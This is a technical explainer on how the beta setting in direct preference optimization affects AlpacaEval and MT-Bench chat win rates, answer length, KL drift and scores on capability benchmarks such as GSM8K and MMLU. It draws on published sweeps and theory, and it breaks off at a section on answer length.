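# How the beta setting in direct preference optimization trades chat win rates against benchmark capability

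## What beta does and what the chat and capability scores measure

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Developers usually apply it after a chat model has learned from examples to follow instructions. The main setting specific to DPO, beta (β), controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the version it started from. A low beta often raises scores on automatic chat tests, partly because answers get longer, but it may reduce accuracy in mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. This section explains the two scales on which experiments report beta and the several tests they use to measure quality.

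### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to do what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high reward. From that reward they subtract a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. The exact solution to this objective can be written as a formula, and Rafailov and colleagues used it to turn the problem into a classification loss on the comparisons. Their method needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

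The starting point is normally a model fresh from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on example answers. A frozen copy of this SFT model serves as the reference model. The data consist of preference pairs: a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Either people or an AI model can do the choosing, and many open experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers. The loss is

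$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w)-\beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where

- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$. It is a product over tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), so its logarithm is a sum over tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same quantity for the reference model, and it never changes.
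- $\rho(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs.
- $\beta$ multiplies both log-ratios.

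Rafailov and colleagues define an answer's implicit reward as beta times its log-ratio. The loss falls as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. Before the first training step, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, whatever the value of beta.

### Low beta, high beta

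Beta determines how large the gap between the two log-ratios must become to reach a given preference probability. For the loss to assign the chosen answer a 90% probability of being the better one, the expression inside σ must reach about 2.2. The gap must then grow to 4.4 with β = 0.5, to 22 with β = 0.1, and to 220 with β = 0.01. Each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the pair becomes correctly ordered. At a high beta, a pair therefore stops having much effect early in training, while at a low beta it keeps changing the model long after the model has moved away from the reference.

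A higher beta therefore means stronger anchoring. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes updates as aggressive at low beta and conservative at high beta. This is a tendency and doesn't guarantee how far a particular run will drift. DPO never samples from the model to check its drift, so *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), calls the KL penalty implicit. The learning rate and the number of steps also limit drift, and a low-beta run with a tiny learning rate can end up close to its reference.

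Some authors describe beta the other way round, as if a higher value meant a stronger push toward the preferences. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), for instance, says a larger beta encourages the model to "explore a larger optimization space". The remark is about SimPO, a variant without a reference model that Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024) and that needs a beta of about 2 to 2.5. The confusion may arise because beta also multiplies the gradient, so a large value looks like a harder push on any single step. Meng and colleagues measured the opposite overall effect, with KL divergence falling as beta rose for both SimPO and DPO. When comparing recipes, it helps to check what an author means by "strong".

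### Length-normalised DPO and its scale

The standard loss sums log-ratios over all the tokens of an answer, so long answers tend to produce large numbers. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, point out that the variance of the log-ratio grows with answer length, and Meng and colleagues add that long answers receive larger gradient updates and can dominate training. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio $\rho(y)$ by the number of tokens in its answer, written $|y|$:

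$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\rho(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\beta\,\frac{\rho(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

Dividing by length changes the scale of beta. If training raises the log-probability of the tokens in a 300-token answer by an average of 0.02 each, the summed log-ratio is 300 × 0.02 = 6. Standard DPO with β = 0.1 turns this into an implicit reward of 0.6, while length-normalised DPO with β = 5 gives 5 × 6 / 300 = 0.1. The normalised version therefore has a weaker anchor to the reference model, even though its beta is fifty times higher. For an answer of this length, a normalised beta of 5 corresponds to a standard beta of about 0.017, and matching a standard beta of 0.1 would take a normalised beta of 30.

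The conversion between normalised and standard beta depends on answer length. A normalised beta of 5 corresponds to a standard beta of 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.005 for a 1,000-token answer. If the chosen and rejected answers differ in length, their log-ratios get different multipliers, so no single standard beta matches. The conversion is therefore useful for little more than estimating orders of magnitude.

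Ahrabian and colleagues tried standard betas from 0.01 to 0.5 and normalised betas from 1.0 to 3.5. Their best standard DPO model wrote answers of about 120 tokens. Dividing the normalised betas by that length gives roughly 0.008 to 0.03, which is around the bottom end of the standard range.

Ai2's post-training recipes have made length-normalised DPO common. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared it with standard DPO and SimPO and found that only the length-normalised version improved on the starting checkpoint overall. Ai2's documentation for its training code, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, lists the normalised loss, `dpo_norm`, as the default. *Olmo 3* reports a beta of 5 for each of its DPO runs, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried only 5 and 10.

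A beta value means little unless the loss type is also given. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used the normalised loss with β = 5 on seven of its eight models and β = 0.5 on the eighth, OLMo-2-1B. With the standard loss, β = 0.5 would keep the model close to the reference model, but with the normalised loss and a 300-token answer, it is equivalent to a standard β of less than 0.002. The same paper describes the DPO objective as inherently length-normalised, which is not true of the standard loss above. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* uses the label "length-normed DPO" for a different method, which adds a separate length term and leaves beta on the standard scale.

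Normalisation does not always help either. When Meng and colleagues added it to DPO, the length-controlled win rate (explained below) rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for a Mistral model whose preference data had a strong length bias, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% for another whose chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths.

### Chat benchmarks

Chat benchmarks give a model open-ended prompts and have a stronger model judge its answers. The table lists the four that appear most often in work on DPO. Errors are standard errors for AlpacaEval and 95% intervals for Arena-Hard.

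| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Score | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Raw win rate | 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw and length-controlled win rate | 0.7 to 1.4 points |
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Mean rating from 1 to 10 | Perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 |
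| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | Up to about ±2.4 points |

In AlpacaEval 2, the judge sees the model's answer and the opponent's in random order and outputs a probability that the model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, and it depends heavily on the opponent. On the leaderboard in PyPI's *alpaca eval* documentation, GPT-4 wins 95.3% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT and was the opponent in the first version of AlpacaEval. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a leaderboard from March 2024 on which GPT-4 wins 23.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, the opponent in AlpacaEval 2. Models of similar quality can therefore score 90% on the first version and 15% on the second.

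The error figures for AlpacaEval 1 come from that documentation and an older copy of it on PyPI, and those for AlpacaEval 2 come from Meng and colleagues. They are about as large as expected for 805 prompts. If two models each have a standard error of 1.3 points, their scores must differ by more than three points to be clearly distinguishable from noise, or somewhat less if the models are compared prompt by prompt. These errors don't include variation between training runs. Following Tulu 3, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained its best configuration with five random seeds and kept the best result, which inflates the score slightly.

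MT-Bench scores a model's answers without comparing them to another model's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 rates the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and the score is the mean of the 160 ratings. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separated training methods poorly, and they attributed small differences to chance. In their experiments, DPO raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-Instruct from 25.3% to 37.9%, while its MT-Bench score went from 8.1 to 8.0. The MT-Bench error in the table is weakly supported, since it comes from a DEV Community blog post that reports deviations of 1 to 3% across four repeats with one small model. Changing the judge has a larger effect than those deviations.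 One of Meng's DPO models scores 7.3 with GPT-4 as judge and 5.9 with GPT-4 Turbo.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench votes, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4 was much worse at checking correctness. On mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. They also found that fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

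### The length-controlled win rate

AI judges tend to favour long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%; when they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%. To correct for this, they estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the opponent's.

1. For every prompt, record the judge's preference and the lengths of the two answers.
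2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the preference from three terms: one for the overall quality of the model against the opponent, one for the difference in length, and one for the difficulty of the prompt.
3. Set the length term to zero and keep everything else.
4. Recompute the predicted probability of a win for each prompt, and average over the 805 prompts.

In symbols, with $m$ for the model, $b$ for the opponent (the baseline) and $z$ for their answers, the regression is

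$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms represent quality, φ represents how strongly length influences the judge, and $\gamma_x$ represents the difficulty of prompt $x$, while ψ sets how much that difficulty affects each model. Dividing by the standard deviation puts length differences on a common scale, and the tanh function makes extra length count progressively less. Dubois and colleagues estimate $\gamma_x$ once from all the models on the leaderboard and fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change old scores.

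This example of the third step uses invented numbers and ignores prompt difficulty. Suppose the quality term is −1, φ is 0.8, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, and the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.39), or 40%. With the length term set to zero, the win rate is logistic(−1), or 27%, so 13 points of the raw score came from length.

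The length correction can raise a model's score as well as lower it, because it compares the model's answers with the opponent's and not with those of its own SFT version. One of the Mistral models that Meng and colleagues trained wrote answers averaging 914 characters after SFT and 1,477 after DPO, compared with 2,049 for its opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. Its answers were still shorter than the opponent's after DPO, and its length-controlled win rate (15.1%) was higher than its raw win rate (12.5%). A corrected score above the raw score therefore does not show that a model has gained nothing from longer answers.

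Length control brought AlpacaEval closer to human judgement. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Length control also made GPT-4 Turbo's win rate vary less between the concise and detailed prompts, with a range of 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1's win rate still varied considerably, from 18.2% to 30.3%, though some of that difference may reflect better content in the detailed answers.

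The regression has no term for style, though judges are also influenced by lists, formatting and text that resembles their own. If a lower beta moves a model toward headings and bullet points that GPT-4 Turbo scores higher, the whole effect appears in the length-controlled win rate as if it were better quality. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include terms for such biases, but the standard score corrects only for length.

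### Capability benchmarks

Capability benchmarks have answers that a program can check. In a multiple-choice test scored by likelihood, the program computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. Evaluators commonly score MMLU (knowledge across academic subjects), ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense) this way. In a generative test, the model writes out a solution. GSM8K tests school mathematics by checking the final number, and HumanEval tests programming by running the short programs the model writes. Some evaluations also make MMLU a generative test by having the model write out its reasoning before it picks an option.

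DPO can affect likelihood-based and generative test scores differently. If a change of style shifts the probabilities of all four answer options together, their order stays the same, and so does a likelihood-based score. A written solution to a GSM8K problem may run to dozens or hundreds of tokens. One bad step spoils the result, and the scoring program still has to find the answer in the text. Ai2 warns that scores on DROP, a reading test, can be brittle because of such parsing problems. A lower score on a generative test may therefore reflect both lost ability and changed formatting.

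Meng and colleagues scored four models on both kinds of test before and after DPO:

| Starting model | MMLU, SFT → DPO | GSM8K, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 60.10 → 58.48 | 28.13 → 21.76 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 60.40 → 60.53 | 40.49 → 40.33 |
| Llama-3-Base | 64.88 → 64.31 | 46.32 → 38.67 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 67.06 → 66.88 | 68.69 → 49.81 |

MMLU scores barely change, while GSM8K scores drop by more than six points in three of the four cases, and by almost 19 for Llama-3-Instruct. An average over benchmarks would hide this drop. Llama-3-Instruct's average across six tests fell by only about one point, because gains on ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA (which tests resistance to common misconceptions) offset most of the fall in mathematics. Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch between the chat format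 and the test format. They tried betas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO but published capability scores only for the best run in each setting, so the table shows how capability changed after tuned DPO runs but not how much of the change was due to beta.

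## What theory predicts when beta is lowered

The RLHF objective behind DPO has an exact solution, which describes how a fully optimised model would change as beta falls. Real training runs stop well short of that solution, often after one to three passes over the data, and beta also affects how fast they approach it. All beta values below are on the standard scale, without length normalisation.

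### The optimal policy

For a prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ (the model, viewed as a distribution over answers) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues solve this in a few steps:

1. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, so the objective is the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
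2. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$.
3. Define a new distribution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise is then $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$.
4. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

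For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model assigns them equal probability, and one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than the other's.

| β | Odds for the better answer | Its probability | KL divergence from reference |
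|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | $e^{20}$ to 1, or about 485 million to 1 | Almost 100% | 0.69 |

With two equally likely answers, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. A real prompt has a vast number of possible answers, so the divergence can be much larger. If the reference odds for the better answer were one to a million, β = 0.1 would raise them to 7.4 to a million, and the model would still almost never write it. At β = 0.01, the odds would be 485 to 1 in favour of that answer.

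With a low beta, the trained model can therefore give answers that the SFT model would almost never have written. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small, so the reward is least reliable on these answers. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, a result known as preference collapse.

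DPO infers the reward from the preference pairs. The margin $m$ is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. If 75% of judges prefer the first answer in a pair, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, which is ten times larger at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.1. But if a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, at any β.

Azar and colleagues designed a variant of DPO called IPO, which has a fixed target margin. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives this target as 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01. It also describes a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. DPO has no such target for a pair with a single label, so the length of training matters as well as beta.

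### From the formula to chat and benchmark scores

The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ amplifies everything in the reward. If judges prefer accurate, well-formatted and slightly longer answers, a lower beta pushes the model further toward all three.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) derives the optimal policy with an explicit length penalty, and the same algebra works for a length bonus. Suppose, for illustration, that the learned reward includes a bonus of 0.001 per token. An answer 100 tokens longer then gets an extra 0.1, which multiplies its odds by 1.1 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

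The length bias in real data can be small. Park and colleagues found that preferred answers in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue data averaged 79.6 tokens, while rejected answers averaged 75.7. In TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Their DPO models still produced answers about twice as long on average, and even longer ones at lower betas.

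However, lowering beta changes more than answer length. When Park and colleagues added the length penalty, low-beta models wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary models trained at β = 0.5, but had moved further from the reference model in KL divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that answer length alone explained the log-ratios of their models' answers better at high beta than at low beta, and better in small models than in large ones. Lowering beta may therefore lengthen answers even as length accounts for a smaller share of what the model has learned. If so, the length-controlled win rate could rise along with the raw one.

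The link to capability benchmarks is less direct. The optimal policy for a prompt depends only on the rewards of answers to that prompt, so the formula alone gives no reason to expect different answers to mathematics prompts if the preference pairs contain no mathematics. But all prompts share the same network weights, so an update that makes chat answers warmer or longer can also change how the model writes out a calculation.

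Even on prompts that the pairs do cover, the loss compares only two answers and leaves the rest unconstrained. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, in which the first is labeled better than the second once and worse once. The loss is at its minimum if the model splits its probability evenly between those two answers, but also if it puts essentially all its probability on the third, which nobody rated.

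They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy version of text generation, with a single preference pair and betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. At all three values, the network assigned substantial probability to sequences outside the training data, so a high beta doesn't remove the problem. The experiment doesn't show that a low beta makes it worse, because the DPO runs were noisy and the trends were similar across betas.

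Their argument about beta treats DPO token by token. The value of a half-written answer then combines the estimated values of all possible next tokens, and a lower beta pulls the result toward the highest estimate. At low beta, one overestimate can therefore dominate, even if the token is rare. Suppose the reference model gives 1% probability to a token whose value is wrongly estimated at 1, and every other token's value is correctly estimated at 0. The combined value is β log(0.99 + 0.01$e^{1/\beta}$), which is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01.

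The theory does not predict whether lowering beta will raise or lower benchmark scores. If the preference pairs favor correct, carefully worked solutions, a lower beta could improve mathematics scores. If they mostly favor conversational style, a loss seems more likely than a gain, since SFT has already trained the model on worked answers and undirected changes to the model are more likely to break a calculation than to improve it.

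### Over-optimisation

Chat quality can also suffer if training goes too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised against this imperfect copy, and tracked the gold score. Optimising too hard against the copy can lower the gold score, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

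DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in one of their original dialogue runs and asked whether over-optimisation was the cause. In the 2024 scaling study, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this systematically by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of beta for each of three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. Each run lasted one epoch (one pass over the data). GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

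Beta clearly affected the final KL divergence, and the win rate rose with KL divergence at first and then fell. Runs with low beta did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as they drifted further from the reference model. The 1B model reached much higher KL divergence than the larger ones at the same settings and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9B model degraded less, especially with IPO. Trends were similar with DPO and SLiC on the Gemma 2 2B model and Anthropic's dialogue data.

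They fitted the hump with a formula from Gao and colleagues,

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $R$ is the win rate, standing in for the gold score, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants ($b$ is not DPO's beta). The fit had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The hump is therefore better established than its exact shape. Adding a length penalty changed the curve without removing the decline, so excess length can't be the whole explanation.

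The study measured only win rates on summarization, a narrow task, and did not test mathematics, coding or knowledge. With 256 prompts, the standard error from sampling alone is about three percentage points for a win rate near 50%. The summaries were also much shorter than typical chat answers, so the beta that gave the highest win rate may not be the best one for other data.

Wu and colleagues found that the best beta depends on the preference pairs. They trained Pythia-1.4B on the HH data, in which the two answers are often close in quality, and the win rate fell from 42% to 33% when they raised beta from 0.1 to 0.5. They then replaced the rejected answers with output from a small SFT model, which made the two answers in each pair easy to tell apart. With this data, a higher beta tended to help, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a low beta causes overfitting.

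### How hard each pair pushes during training

The gradient determines how training moves toward the optimal policy, where it would end. For a pair with margin $m$, the gradient pushes toward a larger margin with strength β × σ(−β$m$). Every pair starts with a margin of zero.

| Margin $m$ | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 25 | 0.0076 | 0.0044 |
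| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

The DPO gradient weights each preference pair by βσ(−βm), where σ is the logistic function and m is the margin, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, the weight is ten times as large with β = 0.1 as with β = 0.01. The two weights are equal at a margin of about 31, and at a margin of 50 the weight with β = 0.01 is more than five times as large as the weight with β = 0.1.

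Under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, a short run could therefore leave the low-beta model closer to the reference than the high-beta model, the reverse of the expected order. In a simplified calculation where the margin grows at a rate proportional to the weight in the table, the low-beta run catches up only when both margins reach about 46.

### Beta as a step size

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tested this effect with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain method that applies each gradient multiplied by the learning rate. The runs trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a preference dataset called HelpSteer3 for six epochs, with the same learning rate for every beta. These are some of the results on held-out pairs:

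| β | KL divergence per token | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

Drift peaks at a beta of about 0.0025 to 0.003 and falls off on both sides. Kruzhilov explains this with a threshold, τ, below which a pair's weight is too small to have any practical effect. Setting β × σ(−β$m$) equal to τ gives the margin at which a pair stops mattering:

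$$m_{\text{stop}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If beta is no more than 2τ, the initial weight of β/2 is already too small, and the model barely leaves the reference. The stopping margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks as beta rises further. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006 in these runs, using the same sweep that the formula is meant to explain, so the good match in shape is only a consistency check.

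The reversal happens at betas far below those in common use. Between 0.01 and 0.3, a lower beta still meant more drift, even with plain SGD. But in Kruzhilov's model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times lower would move the peak from about 0.003 to about 0.03, which is inside the range that developers use.

Most DPO runs use Adam or AdamW, which largely remove this effect. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Beta multiplies both, so it cancels, except for a tiny constant (10⁻⁸ by default) that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Kruzhilov estimates that this constant halves the step size only when beta is around 10⁻⁵ or lower, and that beta effectively cancels between 0.01 and 0.2. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, models with a beta of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed near the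 reference model, while one with a beta of 0.001 clearly learned. RMSProp, the optimiser in the 2024 scaling study, divides by a similar running estimate, so beta should cancel there too.

So with Adam, β = 0.01 doesn't start ten times more slowly than β = 0.1. The σ(−β$m$) part of the weight remains, and it fades sooner at high beta. Adam partly compensates for this because its estimate of the typical gradient size shrinks along with the gradients. A high-beta run may therefore keep updating the model for longer than the table of weights suggests.

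The coupling also makes DPO loss a poor guide to how far a model has drifted. The loss depends only on the product β$m$, so a model with half the beta and twice the margin has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained two sets of models on UltraFeedback with SGD, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After the first epoch, their validation losses never differed by more than 0.005, but the lower-beta models had about three to four times the KL divergence. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a Qwen model as judge, differed by about 14 points.

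### Predictions for beta sweeps

If the data, learning rate and number of steps stay fixed, the theory leads to four predictions:

1. KL divergence from the reference model rises as beta falls. Under Adam this should hold across the usual range from 0.01 to 0.5, and the runs should start out almost alike and separate as margins grow.
2. Answers get longer as beta falls if the preferred answers in the pairs tend to be longer. If the pairs have no length bias, this effect should shrink or disappear.
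3. The chat win rate rises as beta falls, then declines once over-optimisation sets in. The best beta should be higher for small models and for pairs that are easy to tell apart.
4. Benchmark scores change more at low beta, and the direction depends on what the pairs reward. Scores on tasks far from the preference data are the most likely to fall.

For short runs, the first prediction is most reliable when the betas are far apart. If margins never get much beyond 10, β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 weight each example's gradient almost identically, apart from the factor of β that Adam cancels, so the two models should be hard to distinguish. With plain SGD or a very low learning rate, even the order is uncertain. The second prediction is then uncertain too, because extra length depends on the model having moved away from the reference model.

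Theory does not predict whether a short run will continue past the peak in win rate. The low-beta summarisation models passed their peak within a quarter of an epoch, but a larger model with a lower learning rate might finish training while its win rate is still rising. Theory also does not predict whether benchmark scores start to fall before or after the chat win rate peaks. If they fall first, choosing beta by win rate alone would lower capability somewhat, even in a run that shows no sign of over-optimisation.

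## Chat win rates and answer length across beta values

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran plain DPO at five values of beta and kept everything else the same, which isolates beta's effect on chat scores. They report both AlpacaEval 2 win rates but no answer lengths, so the best direct evidence on length is still the 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who counted tokens at three values of beta. All betas below are on the standard scale, except in the runs with length-normalised DPO.

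### Five runs that differ only in beta

Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open base model from Meta, on conversations from the UltraChat dataset, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Every DPO run used AdamW, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 128 pairs, and lasted one epoch (fewer than 500 updates).

| β | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled odds ÷ raw odds |
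|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 17.7 | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 7.7 | 1.39 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 1.55 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.80 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 1.74 |
| SFT model, no DPO | 6.8 | 3.7 | 1.90 |

The last column is a calculation from the two win rates, and it matters for the question of length below.

Lowering beta from 0.80 to 0.01 added 13.8 points to the raw win rate and 12.6 points to the length-controlled one. Most of the gain came from the last step, from 0.05 to 0.01, which added 10.0 raw points and 8.8 length-controlled points. The sixteenfold reduction from 0.80 to 0.05 added only 3.8 points on each measure. Typical standard errors in these experiments were 1.0 to 1.2 points, so the gain from the last step is far too large to be noise, but the 0.4-point difference between the length-controlled scores at 0.10 and 0.30 could easily be noise.

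At β = 0.80, a full epoch of DPO barely changed either win rate. Both are within 0.2 points of the SFT model's, which is less than the sampling error alone (about 0.7 points at a win rate near 4%).

The margins help to explain this shape. Qu and colleagues tracked σ(−β$m$), the factor in a pair's gradient weight that shrinks as the pair becomes correctly ordered. It starts at 0.5, and in the run with β = 0.01 it settled at about 0.34, which corresponds to β$m$ ≈ 0.65, or an average margin of about 65. With β = 0.1, the same margin would reduce the factor to about 0.0015, so the pairs would lose nearly all their influence long before reaching that margin. The training curves also show the factor falling faster early in training when beta starts higher.

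MT-Bench was again less sensitive than AlpacaEval 2. At β = 0.01, DPO nearly tripled the Llama model's length-controlled win rate but raised its MT-Bench score only from 6.3 to 6.6. In a separate pair of models built on Qwen3-8B, the length-controlled win rate doubled from 8.5% to 17.2%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 6.9 to 7.6.

The sweep covers one model, one dataset and one learning rate. A learning rate that suits β = 0.01 may be too low for β = 0.30. If so, tuning the learning rate separately for each beta would remove part of the advantage of low beta.

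There is a second piece of evidence in the same paper that weak anchoring drives the gain. The method that gives *LSC-DPO* its name adjusts beta during training. After each batch it compares β times the average margin with a target, usually 0.4, and lowers beta if the product is too high:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,\exp\big[-\eta\,(\beta m-z^*)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the batch's average margin, $z^*$ is the target and η sets the speed of adjustment. Margins grow during training, so the controller keeps reducing beta to hold the product of the two steady. A run with β fixed at 0.80 scored 6.6%, while one that started at 0.80 under this controller scored 15.2%. Qu and colleagues then changed the target to make up for the learning missed early in the run, when a high beta kept the model close to its reference. The score rose to 19.7%, about what plain DPO scores with β = 0.01 from the start.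 Starting with a high beta therefore does little lasting damage to chat scores, provided beta falls soon enough.

### What the two win rates imply about length

Length probably accounts for more of the improvement than the 1.2-point (9%) difference between the raw gain (13.8 points) and the length-controlled gain (12.6 points).

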